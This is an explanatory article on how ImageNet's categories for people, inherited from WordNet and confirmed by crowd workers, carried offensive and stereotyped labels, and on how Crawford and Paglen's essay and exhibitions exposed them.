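# Bias in the categories of ImageNet-style image datasets, and the art that exposed it

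## What is ImageNet, and where did its categories for people come from?

ImageNet is a database of about 14.2 million photographs in 21,841 categories, which computer scientists use to teach machines to recognise what a picture shows. A team at Princeton University announced it in 2009. The team collected the photographs from the internet and took the category names from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that Princeton psychologists and linguists had begun in 1985. Besides animals, plants and tools, the database came to have more than 2,800 categories for kinds of people, including insults, ethnic groups and judgements of character. In 2019 the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford drew public attention to these categories through exhibitions, an essay and a website that labelled visitors' selfies. ImageNet's makers, who had started their own review the year before, have since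 removed most of the categories for people.

### Learning from labelled pictures

A training set is a collection of examples from which a model learns. In ImageNet, each example is a picture labeled with a category name. A classifier is a program that takes a new picture and returns one of those names. During training, the program predicts a name for each picture and is adjusted when its prediction differs from the label, so nobody has to write rules describing what a dog looks like.

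An early machine shows the procedure at its simplest. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, describe the Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957 to sort images into two classes. Its 400 photosensors read a picture of 20 by 20 pixels. The machine multiplied the value of each pixel, x, by a weight, w, and added up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₀x₄₀₀

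A positive score meant the first class, and any other score meant the second. After a wrong answer, the machine corrected its weights. In the standard form of the rule, it adds the picture's pixel values to the weights if the picture belongs to the first class and subtracts them if it belongs to the second, which moves the picture's score toward the correct class. If any set of weights can separate the two classes perfectly, the Perceptron will make only a limited number of mistakes before it classifies every picture correctly.

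Later image classifiers have millions of weights, arranged in many layers, and choose among hundreds or thousands of names. They still learn by correction against the labels, so they depend on whoever supplied them. A classifier can answer only with names from its list, and the training procedure does not check whether those names are sensible. If a stranger's photograph is labelled with an insult, the correction adjusts the weights to favour that insult, just as it would for "greyhound".

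### WordNet, the dictionary behind the list

The makers of ImageNet took their categories from WordNet, which linguists had compiled for a different purpose. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) explains that the project began as an aid to searching dictionaries by concept instead of alphabetically. It grew into a test of psychological theories about how people store words in memory. Researchers had usually tested such theories on fifty or a hundred words, and the Princeton group wanted to test them on the whole common vocabulary of English.

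WordNet's basic unit is the synset, a set of synonyms that stands for one concept. For example, "board" can mean a piece of timber or a group of people who meet for some purpose, so WordNet has one synset containing "board" and "plank" and another containing "board" and "committee". The synonyms let a reader who already knows English tell the two concepts apart, but they do not explain either one. Where no good synonym exists, the editors added a short definition, called a gloss.

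The editors then linked the noun synsets by the relation "is a". Their test was whether native speakers would accept a sentence of the form "an x is a kind of y". A maple is a kind of tree and a tree is a kind of plant, so "maple" sits below "tree" and "tree" below "plant". One of the longer chains in the dictionary runs, from top to bottom:

entity → organism → animal → vertebrate → mammal → herbivore → odd-toed ungulate → equid → horse → pony → Shetland pony

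Every pony is a horse, but not the other way round, and whatever is true of all mammals is true of the Shetland pony. The editors could therefore record a fact once, high in the chain, and let everything below inherit it. A computer can follow the links up to find what a horse is, or down to list every kind of horse. American Scientist's *The Web of Words* describes these trees as a rough taxonomy of the world, which embodies a theory of knowledge. An image dataset's taxonomy is its full set of categories and how they nest.

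People had their own tree, because Miller and colleagues made "person, human being" one of the 25 top-level concepts for nouns, alongside "animal, fauna", "artifact" and "food". The tree for persons mostly had three or four levels, compared with eleven in the Shetland pony's chain. One of its deepest chains ran from televangelist up through evangelist, preacher, clergyman and spiritual leader to person. Zoologists group ponies and horses by physical features, many of which are visible in a photograph, but the televangelist's chain consists of occupations and roles, which may not be visible at all.

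Miller and colleagues aimed for roughly the coverage of a good college dictionary, whose editors have to record the words people use about one another, including the contemptuous ones. That policy is much less suitable for choosing labels for photographs, but in 1985 nobody at Princeton was proposing to use the list for that purpose.

### Three steps from dictionary to dataset

By 2009 WordNet had about 80,000 noun synsets. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) planned to illustrate most of them with 500 to 1,000 photographs each, about 50 million in all. They worked in three steps, each of which can introduce bias.

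The first was to take the nouns. WordNet had already done some tedious work for the team by separating the senses of ambiguous words. "Crane", to borrow an example from *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), has one synset for the bird and another for the machine, and each became a category of its own. The first release covered twelve branches of the dictionary: mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians, vehicles, furniture, musical instruments, geological formations, tools, flowers and fruit. That made 5,247 categories and 3.2 million images, with no branch for people. The people arrived as the team worked its way through more of the nouns. The team did try to screen out abuse. As Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, recount, it dropped every synset whose gloss contained a warning such as "derogatory" or "slur". Many offensive synsets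 had no such warning and stayed in. (Yang and colleagues include several of ImageNet's original makers, so this is the team's account of its own work.)

The second step was to find candidate pictures. Software sent the synonyms in each synset to several image search engines. Each engine returned only a few hundred to a thousand results per query, so the team created more queries. It added words from higher in the hierarchy if they appeared in the synset's gloss, so that "whippet" was also searched as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". It also translated queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, the team had more than 10,000 candidates per synset on average. Only about one search result in ten showed the thing searched for, because search engines of the time could not analyse the content of a picture and relied mainly on its caption or tags.

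In the third step, the team hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to remove pictures that didn't match their category. Each worker saw one category's name and definition, a link to Wikipedia and a batch of candidate pictures, and clicked on every picture that contained the thing named. Several workers judged each picture independently.

The number of people who had to agree depended on the category. Deng and colleagues noticed that people seldom disagree about whether a picture shows a cat, but often disagree about whether it shows a Burmese cat. For each category, they therefore collected at least ten votes on each picture in a sample to estimate how likely a given pattern of votes was to be right. Two votes in favour and none against gave a 97% probability that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% probability that it showed a Burmese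 cat. People then voted on each remaining picture until the probability passed a set threshold. If no picture in a category could win a majority, the team took this as a sign that the concept was hard to illustrate with pictures.

ImageNet was built on a new scale. Yang and colleagues report that the effort involved over 50,000 workers and over 160 million candidate images, while Hardt and Recht give about 49,000 workers from 167 countries. Roughly one in eleven candidate images was kept.

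The method worked well for the purpose Deng and colleagues had in mind. An independent group checked categories from every level of the hierarchy and found 99.7% of the pictures correct. But the check covered only mammals and vehicles, so the figure is no evidence about the categories for people that came later. Workers also only confirmed or rejected a name that somebody else had chosen. As *Flaws of ImageNet* points out, they never saw an alternative label, and they were not asked whether the name was appropriate. This matters little for a category like Burmese cat, where membership is a matter of fact.

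### Two datasets called ImageNet

The name "ImageNet" refers to two datasets, and nearly every claim about bias in ImageNet depends on which one is meant. ImageNet-21K is the full collection, named for its 21,841 categories. ImageNet-1K is a subset of 1,000 categories that the team fixed for the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, an annual competition that ran from 2010 to 2017. The figures below come from Yang and colleagues and from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

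| | ImageNet-21K (2011 version) | ImageNet-1K (2012 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 21,841 | 1,000 |
| Images | 14,197,122 | 1,431,167 |
| Categories for people | 2,832 | 3 |

The three categories are scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. No one seems to have planned this. In the competition's first year, the organisers picked categories at random and then removed obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they replaced 321, dropping some, such as "New Zealand beach", because nobody could draw a box around one in a photograph. In 2012 they replaced 90 more with dog breeds to test whether programs could tell very similar things apart. The list has not changed since, and Hardt and Recht count 118 kinds of dog in it. They also say that practitioners usually mean this small dataset when they say "ImageNet". So a researcher who has worked with "ImageNet" for years may never have come across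 the categories that Crawford and Paglen objected to.

The small dataset made ImageNet famous. Earlier competitions were more modest. The best known, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010. ImageNet's organisers released more than a million labelled images for training and withheld the labels of at least 100,000 more for testing. They ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. The 2011 winner had an error of 25.8%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network, a many-layered descendant of the Perceptron with 60 million adjustable weights, and cut the error to 16.4%. The runner-up had an error of 26.2%. Russakovsky and colleagues call the result a turning point, and the vast majority of the next year's entries used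 the same kind of network.

That contest persuaded much of the field that large networks trained on large labelled datasets were the way forward. It also gave ImageNet a second use, pre-training, in which engineers train a model on a large general dataset before adapting it to a particular task. Someone with only a few thousand pictures could start from a model already trained on ImageNet. Researchers did this for detecting objects, writing captions and estimating depth from a single photograph, among other things. Other fields built their own versions of ImageNet. *Where have we been?* (Fei-Fei and Deng, 2017) lists counterparts for satellite pictures, three-dimensional shapes, music and medical images.

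### The size of the person subtree

Nearly all the categories for people are in ImageNet-21K, in the branch that its makers call the person subtree. The makers count 2,832 categories in this branch, while Crawford and Paglen count 2,833. By the makers' count, the branch contains 13% of all the categories in ImageNet-21K and about 8.3% of its images, or about 1.18 million. That comes to about 416 images per category, compared with 650 across the whole dataset.

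The person subtree attracted little attention for most of a decade because research concentrated on the competition's 1,000 categories. Yang and colleagues argued that it was time to examine the larger dataset, since accuracy on the competition's test was by then nearly perfect. Meanwhile, ImageNet's makers had offered the larger dataset for research and educational use, and until they suspended downloads in January 2019, anyone who obtained a copy could train a classifier to sort strangers into the person subtree's categories.

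## How can a list of categories carry social bias?

Bias can enter at six points between a dictionary and a trained classifier. The 2009 ImageNet team inherited WordNet's words and their arrangement, tried to find pictures for nearly all of the words, collected the pictures from search engines, and paid workers to confirm them. The sixth point comes when a classifier trained on the dataset must assign one of the category names to every new picture. These steps made sense for dogs and furniture, which may be why few researchers questioned them when the categories were people.

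### The inherited words

The team's filter looked only for warnings in the gloss, so it missed slurs that WordNet's editors had not flagged. Yang and colleagues also found synsets with an offensive word among their synonyms. That word became part of the category's name, which consists of all the synonyms.

Many of the troublesome words are not rude, so a more thorough search for warnings would not have solved the problem. A dictionary editor has no reason to mark "racist" as a slur, but it is an accusation when used to label a stranger's photograph. Neutral words such as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist" can also offend when applied to someone based only on a picture. Unlike a lexicographer defining "convict", someone who files a photograph under that word is calling the person in it a convict. A decade later, ImageNet's makers went through the branch by hand and judged more than half of its categories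 unsafe, meaning offensive in themselves or likely to offend when applied to someone.

### What a category's position implies

The team took over both the words and their arrangement. Every link in the arrangement means "is a kind of", so a category's position amounts to a statement about it. Some of the statements about categories of people are insulting even where none of the linked words is a slur.

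Crawford and Paglen, in *Excavating AI*, their essay of 2019, give the example of "hermaphrodite", an outdated and now offensive word for an intersex person. Its path in ImageNet ran:

Person > Sensualist > Bisexual > Hermaphrodite

This means, by the editors' own rule, that an intersex person is a kind of bisexual and that a bisexual is a kind of sensualist, someone given to bodily pleasure. The first statement is false because it confuses anatomy with attraction, and the second because it treats a sexual orientation as self-indulgence. A program that collects everything below "sensualist" repeats these errors, because it also collects the photographs filed under the other two categories.

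A second example from the essay is less convincing. Crawford and Paglen note that the category "human body" sits under "natural object" and contains only male and female bodies, and they infer an assumption that only those two are natural. But "natural" probably just separates bodies from manufactured things, which WordNet files under "artifact". The category still leaves no place for intersex people, whom the hierarchy files under sensualists.

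Crawford and Paglen compare the "hermaphrodite" path to the Library of Congress's former practice of classifying books on gay subjects under a heading for abnormal sexual relations, which librarians persuaded it to change in 1972. In *Let's Not Homosexualize the Library Stacks*, Adler (2015) reconstructs that history from the Library's correspondence and shows that the librarians achieved less than this summary suggests.

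Many libraries shelve their books by the Library's scheme. Its first printed edition, in 1910, placed homosexuality within "Abnormal sex relations". Adler thinks the section was probably modelled on *Psychopathia Sexualis*, a nineteenth-century psychiatric catalogue of sexual behaviour. The card catalogue listed Jeannette Foster's 1956 literary study, *Sex Variant Women in Literature*, under the subject heading "Sexual perversion". Around 1970 the cataloguer Sanford Berman, the librarian Steve Wolf and the American Library Association's Task Force on Gay Liberation began pressing for changes. The Library responded by removing an indentation from the printed scheme, so that homosexuality appeared at the same level as "Sexual deviation" instead of under it.

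Correcting the printed hierarchy removed the statement but did not change the order of the books on the shelves. In 1989 a reader at the University of Washington complained that works on gay men and lesbians stood beside works on child molestation. The Library's chief of subject cataloguing replied that this was "an accident of classification", since every topic has to stand next to some other topic. Adler argues that the placement instead resulted from the 1910 decision.

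In 1972 an official had given Wolf a different defence, that cataloguers do not establish usage and so "can never be found in the vanguard of social change". The official said they merely adopted the terms that authoritative American writers used. Adler answers that the Library chose which writers counted as authoritative. It relied on psychiatrists, although it also owned books by authors such as Edward Carpenter, who wrote about homosexuality from experience and rejected the label "perversion". ImageNet's makers could similarly say that they took their list from a dictionary and that dictionaries record how people speak. The same answer applies, because they chose the dictionary and chose to attach its words to photographs.

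### Bowker and Star on classification

Bowker and Star had published a general account of such cases, *Sorting Things Out* (1999), before the ImageNet team began. It covers the international list of diseases, a classification of nurses' work and the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. Bowker and Star describe a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to get some kind of work done. Ideally, the system follows consistent principles, its boxes do not overlap, and there is a box for everything. They had never seen a working system that met all these conditions and doubted that one could.

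ImageNet's person subtree meets none of these requirements. It mixes occupation, kinship, nationality, religion and conduct. Its categories overlap. For example, "bridegroom" occurs twice, once for a man who has recently married and once for a man at his own wedding. A classifier built on the subtree also has no category for a person who fits none of the existing ones, as the softmax example below will show.

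No classification system fits every case, so whoever builds one has to decide which cases will fit well. In Bowker and Star's words, each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They do not think this is bad in itself, because nobody can avoid it, but they call it dangerous because classifications become built into forms, shelves and software, where people use them without noticing that anyone made a choice. In South Africa, for example, the state began sorting the whole population into four racial groups in 1950, and these groups determined where people could live and work. More than 100,000 people appealed against their classification, and the authorities rejected most of the appeals. Bowker and Star use "torque" to mean the strain on a person's life when its actual course conflicts with their official category.

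ImageNet never had that kind of power over anyone. The general argument alone also cannot show that one list is worse than another, because if every category favours some point of view, so would any replacement for ImageNet's categories. It does show that a list of categories for people needs a justification, and that having taken the list from a dictionary is a weak one. The case against the "hermaphrodite" path is stronger because it doesn't depend on the general argument. The path fails WordNet's own test of what "is a kind of" means.

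### Pictures for every noun

Deng and colleagues wanted pictures for most of WordNet's nouns. For a category like "whippet", the only difficulty is finding enough of them, but for categories of people it is often unclear what the picture should show. Yang and colleagues ask how anyone could tell from a picture that a person is a philanthropist. Crawford and Paglen found separate categories for "assistant professor" and "associate professor", although the two ranks don't look different. They cite the linguist George Lakoff, who held that some nouns are more "nouny" than others, with "apple" more nouny than "light" and "light" more nouny than "health". ImageNet represents all such nouns in the same way, as a name with a set of pictures.

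The team's voting rule required more agreement for harder categories, so those categories ended up with fewer pictures or none. This safeguard was too weak at ImageNet's scale, because a few of the many candidate pictures would usually pass, and a category stayed in the dataset as long as some of its pictures passed.

The pictures that passed the vote were also unrepresentative. In the post announcing their review, Yang and colleagues give the example of "Bahamian", which means a native or inhabitant of the Bahamas. Most of its pictures showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Search engines had returned the most visually distinctive pictures for the word, and workers then agreed only on the most distinctive of those. A worker can't tell that a person in a T-shirt is Bahamian, so a photograph like that tends to be rejected, while one of the costume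 passes easily. In this case, the voting rule that protected the quality of the dog pictures made the pictures of Bahamians less accurate.

Familiar categories show the same distortion. Yang and colleagues found that "mother" contained mainly women holding children, although mothers also go to work, and that "beekeeper" contained mainly people surrounded by bees. They also cite earlier research which found that image searches for occupations exaggerated the real imbalance between men and women in each job. Checking the pictures one at a time won't reveal the distortion, because every label may be correct while the set as a whole gives a false idea of what mothers look like.

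A classifier's high accuracy on a category shows that the category's pictures look alike, which may have little to do with the people it names. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 143 of the categories for people that they had not judged unsafe, using 700 pictures per category, and tested it on another 200 from each. It was right 55.9% of the time overall, but 89% of the time on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, even though no photographs of such people exist. The search engines had supplied pictures of ancient artefacts, some with no person in them, and the workers had accepted them. The classifier had learned to recognise the artefacts' distinctive colours and shapes. The labels for "conversational partner" were mostly correct, but accuracy was only 20.5% because the pictures of people talking had so little in common.

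### Workers who lean towards yes

The workers could have rejected more of these pictures if the team had asked them a different question. In effect, the team repeatedly asked them "is there an X here?" Yang and colleagues report that people tend to answer yes to such a question even when the evidence in the picture is weak, especially when the picture fits a stereotype.

In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) measured how much the labels depend on the question workers are asked. They took 10,000 images from the competition's dataset, ten from each of its 1,000 categories. For each image, they collected other plausible names from the predictions of ten existing classifiers and asked workers the original yes-or-no question about each name separately. For nearly 40% of the images, workers chose some other name at least as often as the one in ImageNet.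 This was partly because over a fifth of the images showed objects from two or more categories. But workers also accepted names that could not all be true of the same object, because non-experts cannot be expected to distinguish 24 breeds of terrier.

A worker's yes therefore meant only that the name was possible, not that it was the best one available. Tsipras and colleagues point out that when several names were possible, the search engine had in effect determined the label before any worker saw the picture. Their images mostly showed animals and objects, which usually have a correct label that an expert could supply. But no expert could say which photographs show philanthropists, so a worker inclined to say yes has even less reason to say no.

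### A forced choice

The last step takes place inside the trained classifier. For each new picture, the program computes a score for every name on its list. It then usually turns the scores into probabilities with a formula known as softmax, in which e is the constant 2.718…:

probability of a name = e^(score of that name) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all the names

Suppose a classifier can choose from only three names and receives a photograph of a man in a field. The scores in this table are invented.

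| Name | Score | e^score | Probability | Probability with "convict" deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Convict | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.45 | – |
| Philanthropist | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The program returns "convict", the name with the highest probability. If an engineer deletes that name and leaves the other scores alone, the program returns "farmer" instead. The probability of "farmer" rises from 0.37 to 0.67 and that of "philanthropist" from 0.18 to 0.33, even though the photograph is the same and there is no new evidence for either name. The formula makes the probabilities of all the names on the list add up to 1, so deleting one name raises the probabilities of the rest.

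For the same reason, the program's output cannot show that none of the names fits. If we subtract 10 from each score, "farmer" gets –9.0, "convict" –8.8 and "philanthropist" –9.7, which are low scores that a picture of an empty road might get. The probabilities are still 0.37, 0.45 and 0.18, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The probabilities must also add up to 1, so "farmer" and "philanthropist" cannot both get a high probability, even for a picture of a farmer who gives money away.

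Engineers can get round this by adding a category called "other", or by having the program return no answer when the highest probability falls below some threshold. But a threshold is a crude tool. With the threshold at 0.5, the program in the example would have returned no answer while "convict" was on the list, but would have returned "farmer" once "convict" was removed. The compilers of the international list of diseases handled the problem more carefully. Bowker and Star found boxes marked "not elsewhere classified" throughout that list, but never at the top level, so that doctors could record doubtful cases close to where they probably belonged. In the basic ImageNet design, the classifier gives every person it is shown one of the names on the list.

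### Biased categories and unequal numbers of pictures

When computer scientists call a dataset biased, they often mean that it contains too few pictures of some group. Bias in the categories is a different problem, and Yang and colleagues treat the two separately. "Programmer", for example, is a reasonable category, and if nine out of ten of its pictures show men, the dataset's makers can add pictures of women or remove some of the men. But if the category is a slur, it insults the people pictured even when the pictures are balanced by sex, age and skin colour.

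*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) helps to distinguish these problems by sorting the tests that researchers run on image-labelling systems. A dataset can pass one kind of test and fail another. Some tests look for labels that should not be there at all. Others compare how often different groups appear or receive a given label, and still others compare how accurately a system labels each group.

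Crawford and Paglen's example is Diversity in Faces, a dataset of almost a million photographs from Flickr. IBM published it after critics had shown that the company's software often failed to recognise people with darker skin. IBM aimed for an even spread across measures such as skin tone, age, gender and facial structure. This balancing did not change the categories, and the dataset still sorted everybody into male or female, based on guesses by three paid workers per picture. But the original complaint against IBM was valid, and revising the category names would not have fixed the problem, because the software needed to work on more faces.

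The two problems occur together in the category "Bahamian". The word is not offensive, and the category's obvious fault is that it has too few pictures of Bahamians in ordinary clothes. Adding such pictures would make the category more accurate, but it would also remove most of what a classifier could learn from, because Bahamians in ordinary clothes look like many other people. The unbalanced pictures hid a fault in the category itself, since a photograph cannot show nationality.

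### Representational harm

A label can do harm even if nobody loses a job or a loan because of it. Researchers call this representational harm: harm done by depicting or labelling a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, apart from any decision based on it. They contrast it with allocational harm, in which a system unfairly deprives people of some opportunity or resource. Katzman and colleagues distinguish four types in image labelling, and the faults described above supply examples of each:

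- **Demeaning** a group means suggesting that its members deserve less respect. A slur does this openly. So does the label "costume" on a photograph of a religious group's wedding clothes.
- **Stereotyping** means repeating over-general beliefs about a group. Some systems have labelled female doctors as nurses, and ImageNet's pictures of Bahamians belong here too.
- **Reifying** means treating a social group as natural and fixed, with boundaries that anyone can see. Any category that assigns race or nationality from a photograph has this effect.
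- **Erasing** means failing to recognise a group, as when a system does not apply the label "person" to people wearing hijabs, or when a list of bodies includes only male and female ones.

Another complaint is that a system gives people an identity without asking them. Katzman and colleagues class this as a harm to the individual, because they reserve "representational harm" for damage to a group's standing. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) instead counts it as a fifth type of representational harm. The distinction matters for ImageNet because a woman who finds her holiday photograph labelled with an insult has a personal grievance, whether or not the label also harms women as a group.

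It is harder to say whether a label does harm if hardly anyone sees it. Katzman and colleagues stress that people form beliefs from the labels they read on images, which suggests that an unread label in a research dataset does little damage. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines representational harm more broadly, as the entrenching of a harmful social hierarchy. Under this definition, the harm occurs as soon as a system produces the output, and any effect on people's beliefs or feelings is an additional harm. The paper is about programs that generate language, but its definition applies readily to a classifier that labels a face. It applies less easily to the dataset itself, because a label stored in a file is not yet an output about anyone new.

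The four types also explain why deleting categories doesn't fully solve the problem. Removing a slur does no harm, but removing every label for a religion, an ethnic group or a sexual orientation can erase those groups, even though it prevents a system from demeaning or reifying them. Katzman and colleagues give the example of a system that has names for Christian objects but none for a menorah. They add that the right choice depends on how the system is used. A social media company might drop such labels to avoid giving offence, while designers of a system that describes pictures to blind people might decide that leaving a group out is worse than sometimes getting it wrong. The librarians who challenged the Library of Congress faced the same choice. They wanted readers to be able to find books on gay subjects, so they asked the Library to move the category out from under "perversion" and,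 later, to use the word "gay".

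## What did Crawford and Paglen do when they "excavated" training data?

Crawford and Paglen came to ImageNet from outside computer vision. Crawford had co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University, and Paglen was known for long-distance photographs of secret military bases. They spent two years looking through hundreds of image collections that researchers had used to train computers. These ranged from collections used in face-recognition experiments in the early 1960s to sets of millions of pictures scraped from the internet. In September 2019 they published their conclusions in *Excavating AI*, and over the next few months showed many of the pictures in Milan, London and Paris.

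### Reading a dataset in layers

Crawford and Paglen call their method an archaeology of datasets. Archaeologists work out how people lived from the things they left behind. Crawford and Paglen went through pictures and labels in a similar way, to find out what a dataset's makers had taken for granted. They read each dataset at three layers: the taxonomy, the single category and the single labelled image. At each layer they looked for the beliefs that someone would need to hold for the arrangement to make sense. Applied to ImageNet, the method gives results like these:

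| Layer | Example from ImageNet | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | "Person" is one of nine top-level branches, alongside "plant", "artifact" and "fungus" | People come in kinds, as plants and tools do |
| Category | "Assistant professor" and "associate professor" are separate categories | A promotion changes how someone looks |
| Labelled image | A young woman lying on a beach towel appears under "kleptomaniac" | This woman steals compulsively, and the picture shows it |

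The essay's most memorable examples come from the third layer. A pregnant woman asleep in an aeroplane seat appears under "snob", a child in sunglasses under "failure", and a man eating a sandwich under "selfish person". A doctored photograph of Barack Obama in a Nazi uniform appears under "Bolshevik", an insult that doesn't even match the uniform. Another picture, of a toddler in dirty, tattered clothes holding a soot-covered doll, is labelled "toy", which is correct for the doll but leaves out the child.

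The first two layers give firmer evidence than the third. Anyone can check the list of categories and see that ImageNet had one for kleptomaniacs. The pictures are closer to anecdotes, because Crawford and Paglen picked them from about 1.2 million and don't estimate how many of the others have labels as bad.

Crawford and Paglen report that the category with the most pictures in the person subtree was "gal", with 1,664, followed by "grandfather" (1,662), "dad" (1,643) and "chief executive officer" (1,614). They see "the outlines of a worldview" in this ranking, but it is weak evidence of what anybody believed. Only 50 pictures separate first place from fourth, and the totals depend on how many pictures the search engines returned and the workers accepted.

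### The argument of the essay

From these finds Crawford and Paglen build a general argument about computer vision. They hold that its training sets depend on four assumptions:

1. Concepts are fixed and universal. "Corn", "gender" and "loser" all exist, and each means the same thing everywhere.
2. Each concept has an essence, something that all its instances share, and this essence is visible.
3. A program can find the essence by comparing enough labelled pictures. Pictures of losers will turn out to have a pattern that pictures of farmers lack.
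4. All concrete nouns are equally easy to picture, and so are many abstract ones, such as "happiness".

In their view, nobody has justified these assumptions, and people once used similar ones to judge strangers' character and race by their looks. They conclude that nobody can build a training set from a "neutral", "natural" or "apolitical" position. Collecting, sorting and labelling pictures is itself a form of politics, they say, and deleting offensive words or balancing the numbers of each group is not an easy technical fix.

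The fourth assumption fits ImageNet well, since its makers put "apple" and "debtor" through the same procedure.

An ImageNet label doesn't record who said it or when, so a passing opinion appears as a permanent fact. In *A Politics Of The Image*, an interview with Paglen at the London exhibition, Barry noticed Obama on the wall under headings that included "oligarch", "traitor" and "drug addict". Obama took office in the year that ImageNet appeared, and these are presumably his opponents' insults. Deng and colleagues allowed for disagreement by collecting more votes on the harder categories, but they did not ask whose meaning a label expressed.

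The second and third assumptions are stronger than a classifier needs. Armchairs, deckchairs and office chairs may have no single visible feature in common, yet a program can learn to tell most of them from other things. It can also learn patterns unrelated to the concept, as when a classifier learned to recognise people of ancient times by the artefacts in the pictures. A dataset's makers therefore don't need to believe in essences, but they do have to assume that the pictures under a name look alike because of what the name means. That assumption is plainly unsafe for "kleptomaniac", because a compulsion to steal doesn't show in a photograph of someone on a beach. The same objection is enough to condemn ImageNet's categories of character, belief and financial status, but it doesn't apply to "greyhound".

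The conclusion, however, covers every training set, and whether it is true depends on what "neutral" means. No training set is neutral if the word means that nobody's choices shaped it. But a set of dog pictures can be neutral if the word means that the labels are true and insult nobody. Crawford and Paglen's own examples rely on the second meaning. They call some of ImageNet's labels nonsensical, which implies that other labels would make sense.

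Crawford and Paglen could reply that a true label can still be political, because somebody decided which distinctions to draw and whose pictures to take. The toddler filed under "toy" supports this point. But the reply, like Bowker and Star's general argument, applies to every dataset, so it cannot show that one is worse than another. Crawford and Paglen themselves allow that "apple" might seem "reasonably uncontroversial".

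### Physiognomy, old and new

Physiognomy is the belief that people's faces and bodies reveal their character. Crawford and Paglen cite an essay by the artist and critic Allan Sekula on its connection with photography. In *The Body and the Archive*, Sekula (1986) explains that Johann Caspar Lavater revived physiognomy in the late 1770s and tried to make it systematic. Lavater divided the head into parts, such as the forehead, nose and chin, gave each part a meaning, and combined these meanings to judge the person's character. Soon after 1800, the Viennese physician Franz Josef Gall developed phrenology, the practice of inferring mental faculties from the shape of the skull. Both practices became very popular. In the 1840s, American employers advertising jobs often asked applicants to send in a phrenological analysis.

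Gall's account of how he began, which Sekula quotes, resembles the making of a training set. Gall invited cab drivers, street porters and other poor workers to his house, gave them money, wine and beer, and encouraged them to describe one another's good and bad qualities. Then he examined their heads. The heads served as the data, and the labels came from people who, unlike ImageNet's workers, had met those they described.

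ImageNet most resembles physiognomy in its results. A program trained on the person subtree takes a stranger's picture and returns a judgement of character, which is what Lavater offered to do. Unlike the physiognomists, ImageNet's makers had no theory of faces to defend. They acquired the label "kleptomaniac" because they were working through a dictionary.

Many of ImageNet's labels also depend on something other than the face. Launay, in *The Image-Force*, a review of the Milan exhibition, observes that a person holding a microphone is labeled an announcer and a person holding a snake is labeled a charmer. The man labeled with a string of words for alcoholics is drinking a beer. These are hasty inferences from what someone is doing, so the comparison with physiognomy works better for software that looks at the face alone. Crawford and Paglen's selfie website did so whenever it could find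 a face, and others can use datasets such as UTKFace, which labels faces by race and gender, to do the same.

### The exhibitions in Milan, London and Paris

"Training Humans" ran from 12 September 2019 to 24 February 2020 at the Osservatorio, a gallery of the Fondazione Prada in Milan. The foundation called it the first major photography exhibition devoted to training images, in a statement reprinted in Arts Summary's *Kate Crawford* (2019). Paglen, in *Training Humans*, describes the images both as vernacular photography (everyday pictures, such as snapshots, not taken as art) and as infrastructure that digital platforms rely on. McKim (2019), in *Trevor Paglen trains his sights on the rise of machine vision*, counts 17 training sets in the show, mostly displayed as printed samples.

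Visitors first met an enormous human eye, hanging at the entrance, with a fingerprint on its back. Both came from biometric datasets. According to Bottani (2019), in *L'occhio della macchina*, the entrance floor held early collections from military and scientific research, and the floor above held sets from the internet era. Launay's review gives the details:

- The mathematician Woodrow Bledsoe's face-recognition report of 1963 came from a research programme whose money is thought to have come from the CIA.
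- FERET, a US Department of Defense project of 1993–96, contained 14,126 pictures of 1,199 people.
- A 2011 set consisted of police photographs of people who had been arrested several times and had since died. The FBI provided them.
- The Selfie dataset of 2015 contained 46,836 selfies that researchers at the University of Central Florida had taken from Instagram.

Together, the sets showed how the sources of face images had changed. FERET's subjects had volunteered. The people in the police photographs had no say, and those in the Selfie dataset had only posted a picture of themselves online. Launay points out that before social media, researchers who wanted many pictures of the same person over several years had two main sources: celebrities and convicts.

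The exhibition also included pictures from ImageNet's person subtree and a screen that labelled visitors with its categories. A final machine estimated each visitor's age, sex and emotion. It classified Bottani as female, between 25 and 32, and afraid, but by her account only the sex was correct.

The London exhibition, "From 'Apple' to 'Anomaly'", was Paglen's own and dealt only with ImageNet. It ran in the Barbican Centre's Curve gallery from 26 September 2019 to 16 February 2020. In *From ‘Apple’ to ‘Anomaly’ (Pictures and Labels)*, Paglen (2020) says it used about 30,000 individually printed photographs, roughly one in every 470 in the dataset. The photographs covered a long curving wall, clustered under their category names.

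A separate wall held a reproduction of René Magritte's 1964 painting of an apple, which bears the French words for "this is not an apple". Magritte's joke is that a painted apple is only paint. LensCulture reports that Paglen overlaid the picture with the boxes and labels that an image-recognition system would use. One box was labeled "red and green apple", and another labeled the words "a large white sign".

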